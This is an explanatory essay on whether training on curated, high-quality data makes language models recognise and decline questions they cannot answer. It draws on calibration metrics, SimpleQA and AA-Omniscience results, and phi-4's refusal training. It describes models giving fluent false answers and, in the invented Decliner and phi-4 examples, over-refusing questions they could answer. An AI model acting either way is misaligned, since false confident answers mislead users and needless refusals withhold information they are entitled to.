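# Does training on curated, high-quality data teach language models what they do not know?

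## What it means for a model to know what it does not know

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Many people look up facts with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which all run on such models. The answers are often right, but when a model lacks a fact, it may produce a false statement that sounds just as fluent and confident. Researchers call such a statement a hallucination. Most users would rather be told that the model does not know.

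One proposed remedy is to train models on cleaner, more accurate and better-written text, in the hope that they will also learn the limits of their own knowledge. Whether that hope is reasonable depends a good deal on what "quality" and "knowing" mean, because people use both words in several ways.

### How a language model gets its knowledge

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. After "The capital of Australia is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Canberra" and some on "Sydney". The procedure has no separate step for checking whether the model knows the answer, so it generates "I don't know" the same way as any other text, based on the probability of each token.

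Those probabilities depend on the model's weights, or parameters, which are billions of adjustable numbers set during pre-training, the first and longest stage of training. The model predicts the next token across a very large body of text, mostly from the web, and after each batch of predictions the training program adjusts the weights to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) stresses that this text has no labels marking statements as true or false, and that the model is trained only on examples of fluent language.

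Pre-training produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who helped found OpenAI, called base models "autocomplete" in an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He also said that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI system, had astonished him. Its developers briefly trained a base model on text that looked like conversations, and it became an assistant almost at once while keeping what it had learned in pre-training. In this second, shorter stage, called supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers to example prompts.

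Two further kinds of training usually follow. In preference training, people (or another model) compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the model is trained to make answers of the preferred kind more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a scoring rule rates each attempt, and training raises the probability of the tokens in the attempts that scored well. In Karpathy's example, the model attempts a maths problem a hundred times and reaches the textbook's answer in three of them. Training then reinforces everything in those three attempts, including the wrong turns. The two methods overlap because developers often turn people's preferences into a scoring rule and use it for reinforcement learning.

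A model's parametric knowledge is the set of facts it can produce from its weights alone, without a search engine or a document to read. A closed-book question is one the model must answer without such help. Closed-book questions are the natural way to study what a model does not know, because a model with search can look up the facts it lacks. But such a model still has to recognize when it needs to search. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) argue in *AA-Omniscience* that a model with a poor sense of its own knowledge will call on tools it does not need and neglect the ones it does.

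### Three things called knowing one's limits

In the weakest sense, a model knows what it does not know if it has an internal signal, meaning a quantity researchers can compute from the model that tends to be higher when it knows the answer than when it does not. One such quantity is P(True). The researcher shows the model a question with a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is correct, and measures how strongly the model favours "True" over "False" as its next token. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to the open model Qwen3-14B. It subtracts the model's raw score for "False" from its raw score for "True" to get z, then converts z to a number between 0 and 1 with the formula 1 / (1 + e^−z). This method does not require the model to express doubt in words.

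One way to judge such a signal is to measure how often a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. This probability is the area under the ROC curve. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one.

Calibration is a stricter requirement. A model's confidence must match its accuracy, so that, for example, three quarters of the answers it gives with 75% confidence are right. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, tested the calibration of OpenAI's models of the time. When they asked each model to state a percentage along with its answer, the models consistently overstated their confidence. They also asked each model the same question 100 times and counted how often its most frequent answer came up. Accuracy rose with that frequency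 in every model.

A confidence score can separate right answers from wrong ones without being calibrated. Suppose a model assigns 99% confidence to every answer it gets right and 95% to every answer it gets wrong. The scores are badly calibrated, but they sort the answers perfectly, and a developer could correct them by checking a sample of answers and rescaling. Suppose another model is right half the time and assigns 50% to every answer. It is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help in deciding which answers to trust, and rescaling can't fix that. Terven and colleagues therefore treat finding an informative score, calibrating it and setting a cut-off as separate operations.

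Most users care about whether a model abstains in the right places, and this sense of knowing what it does not know requires a confidence cut-off. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), defines abstention as refusing to answer a query, and includes partial forms such as a guess with a disclaimer. It gives three grounds for abstaining: the question may have no answer as posed, the model may not be confident enough in its answer, or answering may conflict with human values. Only the second concerns the limits of the model's knowledge. How much confidence is enough depends on the stakes. An answer that is 60% likely to be right may be good enough for someone settling a pub argument but not for a pharmacist.

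A model can have one of these abilities and lack another. Wei and colleagues asked OpenAI's o1-preview, a model from 2024, the same questions 100 times each and found that the frequency of an answer roughly matched its accuracy. Repeated sampling could therefore have separated its reliable answers from its unreliable ones. But when asked once, on the same team's test of short factual questions, it declined 9.2% of them and answered 48.1% incorrectly. The frequency was measured across 100 runs, so the model may not have been able to use it in a single run. Still, its probabilities contained information about its accuracy that its behaviour hardly reflected.

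A model can be calibrated without ever abstaining. For example, a model could end every answer with a percentage for how sure it is. It might date a treaty to 1887 and add that it is 20% sure, and one in five of the answers it gives at 20% would be right. A reader who takes the percentages into account loses nothing, and may prefer these answers to no answer. But a program that copies the dates into a database without the percentages will store many errors.

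A model that abstains on every question never hallucinates, even without any signal of what it does not know. It can also rank well on AA-Omniscience, a test run by the model-testing company Artificial Analysis, where the main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Jackson and colleagues acknowledged that a model declining every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested in 2025. They thought this case rare in practice, since every model attempted at least 42% of the questions.

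Small models have since come much closer to it. In the early September 2026 standings on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page, MiniCPM5-1B, a model of about a billion parameters, had the lowest hallucination rate of any model, at 1%. Its overall score was −1, the best in its size class, which Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed to its declining most of the questions. Its larger sibling MiniCPM5-2B attempted 29% of the questions and answered 8% of the full set correctly (Artificial Analysis, 2026), so it was right on little more than a quarter of the questions it attempted. It seems to decline often in general, while only weakly distinguishing the questions it can answer from those it can't.

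### Calibration error, worked on ten answers

The usual summary of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the answers into groups by confidence, takes the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of answers that are right, and averages the gaps, with each group weighted by its size:

ECE = sum over groups of (answers in the group ÷ all answers) × |average confidence − share right|

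Here are ten invented answers, five of them right, from a model that states a confidence with each.

| Confidence group | Stated confidence of each answer | Right | Average confidence | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100% | 98, 96, 94, 92 | 3 of 4 | 95% | 75% | 0.20 |
| 60–80% | 78, 72, 68, 62 | 1 of 4 | 70% | 25% | 0.45 |
| 20–40% | 35, 25 | 1 of 2 | 30% | 50% | 0.20 |

The error is 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.30. The model was underconfident in the lowest group, which adds to the error just as overconfidence does. Comparing overall confidence (72%) with overall accuracy (50%) without grouping would give a smaller gap of 0.22, because the underconfidence would cancel some of the overconfidence.

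Ten answers are far too few in practice, because a group of two can only be 0%, 50% or 100% right. The choice of groups also affects the result. Wei and colleagues used 15 groups of equal width for stated confidence and 30 groups of equal size for answer frequency.

A more serious weakness of ECE is that it can be zero even when the model's confidence doesn't distinguish one answer from another. This would happen if the model had given the same ten answers with 50% confidence in each. The Brier score, which Terven and colleagues report, is harder to minimize this way. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A model that always reports 50% scores 0.25, while a model that reports 100% for every right answer and 0% for every wrong one scores 0.

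### Measuring abstention

Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. Jackson and colleagues define the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not answer correctly, which also include those it answered partly correctly or did not answer. Precision and recall come from the study of classifiers. The precision of abstention is the share of a model's refusals that were warranted, and its recall is the share of questions warranting a refusal that the model refused.

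To use precision and recall on closed-book questions, we must first decide which questions a model should refuse. A reasonable rule is that it should decline the ones it cannot answer. We can identify these by asking each question repeatedly, in varied wording, without allowing the model to refuse. Suppose we test two invented models this way on the same 100 questions and find that the Guesser knows 40 of the answers and the Decliner knows 50. We then allow both models to decline.

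| | Guesser | Decliner |
|---|---|---|
| Known, answered correctly | 40 | 40 |
| Known, declined | 0 | 10 |
| Unknown, answered wrongly | 54 | 10 |
| Unknown, declined | 6 | 40 |
| **Accuracy** | 40/100 = 40% | 40/100 = 40% |
| **Hallucination rate** | 54/60 = 90% | 10/60 = 17% |
| **Precision of abstention** | 6/6 = 100% | 40/50 = 80% |
| **Recall of abstention** | 6/60 = 10% | 40/50 = 80% |

The Guesser and the Decliner tie on accuracy. The Decliner makes fewer than a fifth as many false statements, but it also withholds ten answers that it knew. This over-refusal does not show up in accuracy, which counts a withheld answer the same as a missing one, or in the hallucination rate. It does show up in precision, which is higher for the Guesser because it declined only six times, and only on questions it could not answer.

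Real models have shown the Guesser's pattern. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko et al., 2025) collects questions that a model should decline for various reasons. Most models had precision close to 1 on most of its datasets, but average recall for the six most accurate models ranged from 0.43 to 0.67. The most accurate of the six, a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek R1, had an average recall of 0.46.

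Recall figures from different papers are not always comparable. Some tests include questions that nobody could answer, and *TIAR* (2026), a paper on training models to abstain, defines recall as the share of these that the model declines. Wen and colleagues also count wrong answers to answerable questions as missed refusals. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), a benchmark on polar science, points out this difference. The two definitions give the same recall in the table above because neither invented model gives a wrong answer to anything it knows.

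Knowing many facts and declining to answer when they don't know are still separate strengths in current models. At the start of November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, at 68%, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

### SimpleQA, a closed-book test

Much of the evidence about guessing comes from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions that Wei and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2024. A typical question is "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" (Michio Sugeno). Human annotators wrote each question to have a single answer that would not change over time. A second annotator answered it independently, and the team kept it only if the two answers matched. To make the questions hard, the writer also checked four answers from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and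 could proceed with a question only if at least one was wrong. Error rates on SimpleQA are therefore a poor guide to how often a model errs on everyday questions.

In SimpleQA, another model grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A response that names the wrong footballer is graded incorrect even if it expresses some doubt. SimpleQA therefore tests whether a model declines to answer when it does not know, and a calibrated model that never abstains would do badly on it.

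OpenAI has published two results close to the invented example. Its o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly, got 75% wrong and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini was slightly less accurate, with 22% correct, but it got 26% wrong and declined 52%. OpenAI reports the share of all questions answered wrongly as the hallucination rate. Under the definition used by Jackson and colleagues, the rates would be about 99% for o4-mini and 33% for gpt-5-thinking-mini.

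Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of the test's questions were faulty, for instance because reputable sources disagreed. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, found more problems, including 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. They removed near-duplicates, balanced the topics and checked the answers against conflicting sources, which left 1,000 questions.

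They also ran the automatic grader ten times on each response in a set to see where it disagreed with itself. It sometimes did so on responses that neither answer nor clearly decline, such as a report that no player of the given name appears in the major football databases. It is hard to tell whether such a response admits ignorance or makes a false claim about the world, and a small part of any measured abstention rate depends on how the grader classifies it.

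### Three things called data quality

In pre-training, "high quality" usually means clean and instructive text. Karpathy said in the same interview that a random document from a frontier laboratory's pre-training set is "total garbage", full of stock tickers and slop, and nothing like a newspaper article. Developers filter such material out or have a model write something better. In *Textbooks Are All You Need*, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained phi-1, a small programming model with 1.3 billion parameters, on about 6 billion tokens of web text they judged to be of "textbook quality" and about 1 billion tokens of textbooks and exercises written by GPT-3.5. It solved 50.6% of the problems on HumanEval, a standard coding test, on the first attempt. This result measures programming skill and does not show whether phi-1 could tell what it did not know.

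In supervised fine-tuning, "high-quality data" usually means answers written by experts. A doctor or lawyer, for example, writes an answer for the model to imitate, and it is considered good if it is correct, complete and clear.

In the remaining, less familiar sense, an example answer can be good for a particular model because it contains only what that model already knows. Suppose a prompt asks when an obscure chemist was born, and a historian supplies the correct year, 1871. Training on this answer gives a model practice in recalling a fact if the chemist appeared many times in its pre-training data, but it gives a smaller model that never saw the chemist practice in stating a date for which it has no basis. The answer that fits the smaller model is "I don't know", which a historian would consider a poor answer. A reader can therefore recognize clean text and expert answers, but has to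 test the model to find out whether an answer fits what it knows.

### The case for "yes"

The argument that good data should teach a model what it does not know has four premises. The version below is a reconstruction, and none of the researchers named here has defended all of it.

1. Truer text leaves fewer falsehoods for the model to learn.
2. Careful text and careful answers teach the model to be careful.
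3. A well-taught model carries a clear internal line between what it knows and what it does not.
4. That line governs what the model says.

If all four hold, a model raised on good data will decline at the right moments without any special training in how to decline.

The premise about truer text is the easiest to accept. A model trained on pages that repeat a popular myth will tend to repeat it, and removing those pages should help. But this addresses falsehoods the model has learned, not facts it never learned, such as an obscure birth date. The premise about carefulness relies on models imitating the style of their training text, which they do. Good textbook writers hedge where the evidence is thin, but the points they were unsure about may not be the ones the model is unsure about.

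The premise about an internal line is a claim about signals. OpenAI gives it some support by arguing that calibration takes much less computation than accuracy. For example, a small model that knows no Māori can simply say so when asked a question in Māori, whereas a model that knows a little has to work out how confident to be. The last premise is a claim about abstention, and o1-preview is already evidence against it as a general rule. If only this premise fails, developers should work on the connection between the signal and the answer rather than on better text.

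Karpathy comes closest to holding the whole view. He predicts that in perhaps 20 years a "cognitive core" of about a billion parameters will hold a productive conversation, and that when it meets a factual question beyond it, "it knows that it doesn't know" and may look the answer up. He expects models to help refine the pre-training data until mostly the cognitive part is left, although he thinks the small model will probably learn from a larger one rather than directly from that data. He offers no mechanism by which refined data would produce the self-knowledge. His view also differs from the reconstruction in an important way, because he wants the core to remember less and look more things up, whereas a model trained on perfectly true text could still remember a great deal.

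*Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023) reports that training on synthetic, textbook-like text appeared to make Microsoft's phi-1.5 produce less toxic output than models trained only on internet data. Falcon-7B, a model trained on web text, answered one prompt with science-fiction clichés about killing, while phi-1.5 answered it in textbook prose. In that case, phi-1.5's tone followed its training text, but a model can sound calm and careful and still get a date wrong.

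Researchers were slow to test this hope directly. When Wen and colleagues surveyed the research on abstention in 2024, they found studies of fine-tuning, preference training and methods applied while a model is answering, but none that examined abstention in pre-training.

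## Models pre-trained on filtered and synthetic text

Cleaner text leaves a model fewer falsehoods to learn only if the cleaning removes false statements. A pre-training set runs to trillions of tokens, far more than people could check for accuracy, so developers rely on automatic filters. Many of these filters rank pages by how closely they resemble text that someone already considers good, rather than by accuracy.

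### How a quality filter chooses text

A standard method is classifier-based quality filtering, which developers used for GPT-3, Llama and PaLM. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, describe how it works:

1. The developer gathers a small reference set of good documents, such as Wikipedia articles or model-written answers to instructions, and a very large crawl of the web.
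2. A small model turns each document into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar documents get similar numbers. Nait Saada and colleagues used 384 numbers per document.
3. The developer takes equal samples from the two collections and trains a classifier to tell from the numbers which collection a document came from.
4. The classifier gives each web document a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to belong to the reference set.
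5. The developer keeps the top-scoring fraction of the web documents and discards the rest.

This procedure does not check statements against the facts. Two well-written biographies that differ only in the birth year will have almost the same embedding, so the filter will tend to keep both or drop both. A forum post that gives the right year in ungrammatical sentences will probably score lower than either biography.

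To score well, a document has to be unlike ordinary web text as well as like the reference set. An ideal classifier gives a document the score r / (1 + r), where r is the share of such documents in the reference set divided by their share of the web. Suppose encyclopedia articles make up 4% of the reference set and 2% of the web, while worked exam answers make up 1% of the reference set and 0.05% of the web. The articles have an r of 2 and score 0.67. The exam answers have an r of 20 and score 0.95, so the filter picks them first, even though the reference set contains four times as many articles.

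Nait Saada and colleagues filtered a web crawl using several reference sets and degrees of strictness, then trained models of 350 million parameters on the results. Stricter filtering generally raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. They also measured each model's loss on the reference set. Loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. If the filter had selected text like the reference set, stricter filtering should have lowered this loss. With most reference sets, the loss first fell and then rose as filtering became stricter, and with two of them the strictest filtering gave a higher loss than no filtering.

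To find out why, Nait Saada and colleagues split one reference set into tenths by classifier score. As the filter became stricter, loss fell steadily on the top-scoring tenth and rose sharply on the bottom one. The filter was selecting text that resembled only part of the reference set, which happened to be the part closest to the benchmark questions. They conclude that such a filter captures a limited kind of "quality", close to similarity of style or subject.

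Filters can also have unintended biases. Microsoft's filter for phi-4, a model described below, favoured pages with scientific and technical keywords, so the developers built a separate process to restore pages on history, art, travel and entertainment. *Register Always Matters* (2025), a study of how different kinds of writing affect pre-training, cites earlier findings that reference sets can be biased in language, topic and demographics. When a filter removes a certain kind of page, it also removes any facts that appear only on such pages.

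Filters can still be useful. *TBDFiltering* (2026), for example, reports that Gemma 3 models trained from scratch on 172 billion filtered tokens did significantly better on eight common tasks than models trained on a random selection.

### Filtering when computing power is plentiful

The gains from filtering may also depend on a shortage of computing power. A developer who has only enough to train on part of the web should pick the best part, but one with more could train on all of it. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) asked which text produces the best model when computing power is unlimited.

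One study took a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions of it. The mildest filter kept about half the text and the strictest kept 2.1%. The study then trained models of various sizes on the unfiltered sample and on each filtered version, for progressively longer. At 15 million parameters, models trained on the unfiltered sample did badly and showed no sign of catching up with those trained on four of the five filtered versions. At 330 million parameters or more, models trained on the unfiltered sample eventually beat those trained on any of the filtered versions. The lowest loss, 3.37, came from a model with a billion parameters trained on the unfiltered sample. A model with that loss is about as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 29 equally likely ones.

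Mohri and colleagues then added junk, both random strings of letters and real web pages with the words shuffled. The smallest model got worse in both cases. The larger ones came close to their earlier performance with the random strings, and with enough training, most of the shuffled sets improved the 330-million-parameter model. The researchers suggest that shuffled text still carries some information. For example, "France" and "Paris" still appear together after "The capital of France is Paris" is shuffled.

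The amount of training needed for unfiltered text to outperform filtered text grew quickly with the size of the sample. The billion-parameter model needed about one pass through the 670-million-token sample, but about ten passes through a sample of 10 billion tokens. Mohri and colleagues extrapolate to a 240-trillion-token version of Common Crawl and estimate that unfiltered text would become the better choice at around 10^30 arithmetic operations. This is about 2,000 times their figure for the largest training runs, and they expect filtering to remain important wherever computing power is limited.

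Large models seem to tolerate irrelevant or garbled text, but Mohri and colleagues expect false statements in otherwise normal text to do harm. A model trained often enough on the claim that Copenhagen is the capital of France will learn that claim. To see how common such statements are, they searched Common Crawl for pages matching questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, and had GPT-5 mini judge whether each page supported or contradicted the correct answer. In astronomy, an average of 2.03 pages per question supported the correct answer and 0.14 contradicted it. The imbalance was nearly as large or larger in the other three subjects they report.

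This check was small and covered textbook subjects, and the web does contain conspiracy theories and popular myths. But if plain contradictions of known facts are this rare, removing them can't prevent much of a model's hallucination. Most matching pages in the sample neither supported nor contradicted the answer, which was the more common problem.

Neither study measured abstention. ARC-Easy is multiple-choice and gives no credit for answering "I don't know." Loss measures how well a model predicts existing text, and a model can improve at this without changing how it responds to questions about things it has never read. The two studies therefore provide evidence about what makes a model capable, but only indirect evidence about what makes it decline to answer when it should.

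### Clean text and the number of facts a model can hold

Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li reported in 2024 that adding junk text to artificial training data significantly reduced the amount of knowledge a model could store. Mohri and colleagues consider this consistent with their own results, in which junk text harmed their small models but not their large ones.

They offer a simple mathematical model of why size should matter. Suppose a linear model has to learn several separate tasks, some useful and some not, and its rank limits how many independent patterns it can represent. If the rank is at least as large as the number of tasks, the model can fit all of them, and the only remaining error is random noise that no model could predict. If the rank is smaller, learning some tasks leaves less capacity for the others, so the model can't fit them all. A language model is far more complicated,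 but this suggests why learning junk could prevent a small model from learning facts without doing the same to a large one.

Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, treat quality in a similar spirit, as something that changes how much a quantity of text is worth. Their formula predicts a model's loss L from its number of parameters N, the number of training tokens D and a quality score Q between 0 and 1:

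L = A / N^α + B / (D^β × Q^γ) + E

The other letters are constants that researchers estimate from experiments, and E is the loss that remains however large the model and its training set become. Since D and Q appear in the same term, a developer can make up for lower-quality text by using more of it. In the simplest version of the underlying argument, a dataset with a tenth of its tokens corrupted trains a model as well as a clean dataset that is a tenth smaller.

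On both accounts, better text works like more text or a bigger model. It can move the knowledge boundary, the line between the questions a model can answer reliably and those it can't. A model that learns 60 of 100 facts instead of 50 will have fewer occasions to guess. It still won't know the other 40, and neither the capacity argument nor the formula predicts what it will do when asked about them.

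### phi-4, a model built on curated data

Microsoft's phi models are the obvious place to look for an answer, because their developers focused on data quality. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) describes the version released in December 2024, a 14-billion-parameter model that Microsoft pre-trained on about 10 trillion tokens, counting repeats.

Synthetic text, meaning text written by other language models, made up 40% of Phi-4's training. Another 15% was web pages that a model had rewritten, 15% was filtered web text, 20% was code, and 10% came from other sources such as academic papers and books. The developers created 50 types of synthetic data, including exercises, discussions and step-by-step solutions. They had models write new material from carefully chosen passages and questions, and in some cases had a model criticize and revise its own drafts. Phi-4 was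 trained on the main synthetic portion almost 14 times.

Abdin and colleagues give two reasons for preferring synthetic text. First, human writing often puts things in an order that is hard to learn from, such as a maths solution that opens with the final answer, whereas a model generates each token from the ones before it. Second, the form of the text affects whether a model can use what it has learned. If a fact appears only in forum posts, a model trained on them will give it a low probability in a chat. Rewriting the posts in the style of a chat assistant makes the fact easier to retrieve. On this account, curation can help a model produce facts that were in its training data but that it couldn't otherwise retrieve.

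The developers explicitly aimed for accuracy and checked synthetic code by running it. For questions without a reliable solution, they generated several answers and used the most common one. They discarded questions as too easy if all the answers agreed, and as too hard or ambiguous if the answers were entirely inconsistent. This filter makes sense if the goal is to teach reasoning, but it also removes many questions to which "I don't know" would have been the model's best response. The filtered data may therefore contain fewer occasions for admitting ignorance than raw text does.

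The results were very uneven. In the table, GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions and MATH is a set of competition math problems. GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model, wrote some of phi-4's training data.

| Test | phi-4 (14B) | phi-3 (14B) | Qwen 2.5 (14B) | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 84.8 | 77.9 | 79.9 | 88.1 |
| GPQA | 56.1 | 31.2 | 42.9 | 50.6 |
| MATH | 80.4 | 44.6 | 75.6 | 74.6 |
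| SimpleQA | 3.0 | 7.6 | 5.4 | 39.4 |

Phi-4 beat its teacher, GPT-4o, in science and mathematics, but on SimpleQA's short factual questions it scored lower than both GPT-4o and its predecessor, phi-3. Size explains part of the gap to GPT-4o, since a model with 14 billion parameters can't hold as many obscure facts as a much larger one. Phi-4 scored lower than phi-3 because Microsoft had trained it to stop guessing.

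### What synthetic text alone did

Before settling on the final mix, the developers ran an experiment that comes fairly close to a test of curated text. They trained a 13-billion-parameter model only on synthetic data and compared it with phi-3, which was trained on both web and synthetic text. The new model scored 12.1 points higher on the coding test HumanEval and 4.9 points higher on MATH, but 14.8 points lower on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. A second model, trained half on synthetic data and half on rewritten web pages, scored 7.7 points lower than phi-3 on TriviaQA. Abdin and colleagues also report that models trained only on synthetic data hallucinated more, but they give no figure.

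A model can hallucinate more simply because it knows less, so this result doesn't necessarily show that good text fails to teach a model what it doesn't know. If two models never decline a question, and one knows 70 of 100 answers and the other 55, the first makes up to 30 false statements and the second up to 45. Yet both have a hallucination rate of 100%, because neither declines when it doesn't know the answer. The synthetic-only models may have been as prone to guessing as phi-3 but known fewer of the answers.

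Another comparison of data mixes fits this reading. A model trained on synthetic data and ordinary filtered web pages scored 6.9 points higher on TriviaQA than one trained on Microsoft's final mix, while one trained on synthetic data and rewritten pages scored 3.7 points lower. The ordinary pages evidently supplied facts that the synthetic and rewritten text lacked. Microsoft therefore kept some ordinary pages in the final mix, although they did little to improve reasoning.

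### How Microsoft taught phi-4 to decline

Abdin and colleagues wanted pre-training to pack as much information as possible into phi-4 "rather than to teach it its own limitations". They report that, without further measures, the model would almost never respond that it did not know an answer. When they asked it a question that was too hard, such as who the 297th highest-ranked tennis player is, it made up a plausible answer.

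Phi-4's developers dealt with this after pre-training, using data made for the purpose. They ran phi-4 several times on each of a set of trivia questions, including some from TriviaQA, to estimate how often it was right. GPT-4o then wrote a correct answer and a refusal for every question. It also wrote a bogus version of each question that nobody could be expected to answer, along with a refusal. In one example from the instructions, a question about when Amelia Earhart crossed the Atlantic becomes one about an unknown "Edgar Greenwood".

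For supervised fine-tuning, the developers chose the example answer according to phi-4's own record:

- If the base model was usually right, the example gave the correct answer.
- If the base model was usually wrong, the example gave the refusal.
- If the question was bogus, the example always gave the refusal.

For preference training, they paired a better response with a worse one. If the base model sometimes answered a question correctly, they marked the correct answer as better than a refusal. If it sometimes answered incorrectly, they marked a refusal as better than the wrong answer. A question with mixed results could supply both pairs, which together ranked a correct answer first, a refusal second and a wrong answer last. The pairs covered only the first five tokens of each response, by which point it has usually begun to answer or decline.

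Together with safety examples, the data made up only about 1% of the first round of preference training and 5% of the second. It was distinctive because it was fitted to one particular model, and a more knowledgeable model would have needed fewer refusals. GPT-4o was prompted to write the refusals as if it were a model that did not know the answer, although it might well know the answer itself.

The effect on SimpleQA was large. Abdin and colleagues present it as a chart, and an anonymous summary page, *phi 4*, gives the shares of wrong and declined answers at the start and the end. A second summary, also titled *Phi-4 Technical Report*, gives the same final shares. The other rows in this table are calculated from these shares.

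| SimpleQA | Base model | Final phi-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Declined | 3.2% | 81.1% |
| Wrong | 90% | 15.8% |
| Correct | 6.8% | 3.1% |
| Hallucination rate | 97% | 16% |
| Share correct when it answered | 7% | 16% |

The number of false answers and the hallucination rate both fell by more than four fifths. The number of correct answers also fell by more than half, although some of those lost had probably been lucky guesses. The model had also become somewhat selective. If it had declined the same number of questions at random, only about 1.3% of all its responses would have been correct, instead of 3.1%. Still, five out of six answers it gave were wrong, so it was far from declining everything it did not know.

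### Why the score fell

Despite the improvement, phi-4's SimpleQA score went down, because the published score is F1. *SimpleQA Failure Analysis* (2026), a status report on the test, defines F1 as the harmonic mean of two shares: correct answers among all questions, and correct answers among those the model attempted. If c is the share of all questions answered correctly and a the share attempted, the formula simplifies to

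F1 = 2c / (1 + a)

Abdin and colleagues illustrate the problem with a hypothetical model that guesses on every question and gets 6% right and 94% wrong. Its c is 0.06 and its a is 1, so its F1 is 6%. After training to reduce hallucination, the model gets 3% right and 3% wrong, and declines to answer the other 94%. Its c is then 0.03 and its a is 0.06, so its F1 is 0.06 / 1.06, or just under 5.7% (Abdin and colleagues give 5.6%). The score falls even though the model now makes 3 false statements per 100 questions instead of 94, and the share of its answers that are right rises from 6% to 50%.

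Attempting fewer questions shrinks the formula's denominator, but never below 1, so abstaining can at most double the score for a given number of correct answers. A weak model that gives up half its correct answers by abstaining therefore always scores lower, however many errors it avoids.

The same formula, applied to the shares in the table, gives an F1 of 6.9% for the base model and 5.2% for the final phi-4. The published figure of 3.0 is closer to the plain share of correct answers. Whichever it reflects, it is a poor measure of how often phi-4 misled its users, and the developers say they chose better behaviour over a better score.

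Abdin and colleagues report that, even after refusal training, phi-4 sometimes invented a biography when asked "Who is X?" about a plausible name. That training had included bogus questions about unknown people, so a lack of related examples does not explain the failure. The researchers expected a search engine to reduce such errors but not eliminate them.

Phi-4's pre-training text was about as carefully curated as any that a developer had described at the time, but its base model declined only 3.2% of SimpleQA questions. After training that included refusals matched to its own failures, it declined 81.1%. The abstention came from the added refusal data rather than the curation. The developers' remark that phi-4 almost never admitted ignorance without the added measures also supports this conclusion, even if a base model should not be expected to decline questions.

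### Later models built on curated text

Developers have continued to curate training data since then, mostly to improve abilities other than recognizing what a model does not know. *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025) describes a 3.8-billion-parameter model that Microsoft trained on high-quality web and synthetic text. It matched models twice its size in mathematics and coding, which Microsoft credits to a synthetic data recipe that emphasized those subjects. Like the phi-1 results, these do not show whether the model declines to answer when it does not know.

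*Olmo 3* (2025) describes in unusual detail how developers choose such data. After ordinary pre-training, the Olmo team trained its base model on a further 100 billion high-quality tokens, including synthetic mathematics and examples of reasoning. The team tested candidate datasets for gains in particular abilities, combined the promising ones, and then fine-tuned models on the mixtures to compare them. A process like this selects datasets that raise the scores the developers track. If none of those scores rewards declining to answer, text that would help a model recognize its limits has no advantage in the selection.

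Olmo 3's developers published the composition of this mix, so researchers can study what each part contributes. Companies with leading commercial models seldom reveal as much. When one of their models has a low hallucination rate, outsiders usually can't tell whether the pre-training text, the later training or both lowered it.

### The experiment that would settle it

To isolate the effect of the quality of pre-training data, researchers would have to train two models of the same size for the same number of steps, one on raw text and one on curated text, and then give both the same fine-tuning. They would also have to test which answers each model knows. Otherwise the model with more knowledge would seem to have better self-knowledge because it had fewer chances to guess. They could then compare the two models' abstention, over-refusal and calibration.

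In 2024, Wen and colleagues noted a gap in research on pre-training, which the filtering studies by Nait Saada and colleagues and by Mohri and colleagues did not fill. Microsoft's synthetic-only models come closest to filling it, but they did not contain the same amount of knowledge as phi-3, and the developers did not publish how often the models abstained or how well calibrated they were.

The phi-4 case refutes the claim that careful curation by itself, without special training, makes a model decline questions it can't answer. Curated text might still give a model a clearer internal signal of what it knows without affecting its answers, or let developers get the same abstention from fewer refusal examples. It might also make abstention less likely, if training on text that always supplies a confident answer makes the model more likely to give one. Abdin and colleagues describe refusal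 training only for phi-4, with no comparable model trained on raw web text, so their results can't distinguish between these possibilities.

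## Why accurate text still leaves a model guessing

No filter removes every false statement, but a model could still hallucinate if one did, because even perfectly accurate text leaves facts out. A model can work out some missing facts from a rule, such as the answer to a new sum. Others, such as birthdays, are arbitrary, and knowing a million of them does not help with the next. OpenAI asked an open-source model for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, an OpenAI researcher, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai was born in the autumn.

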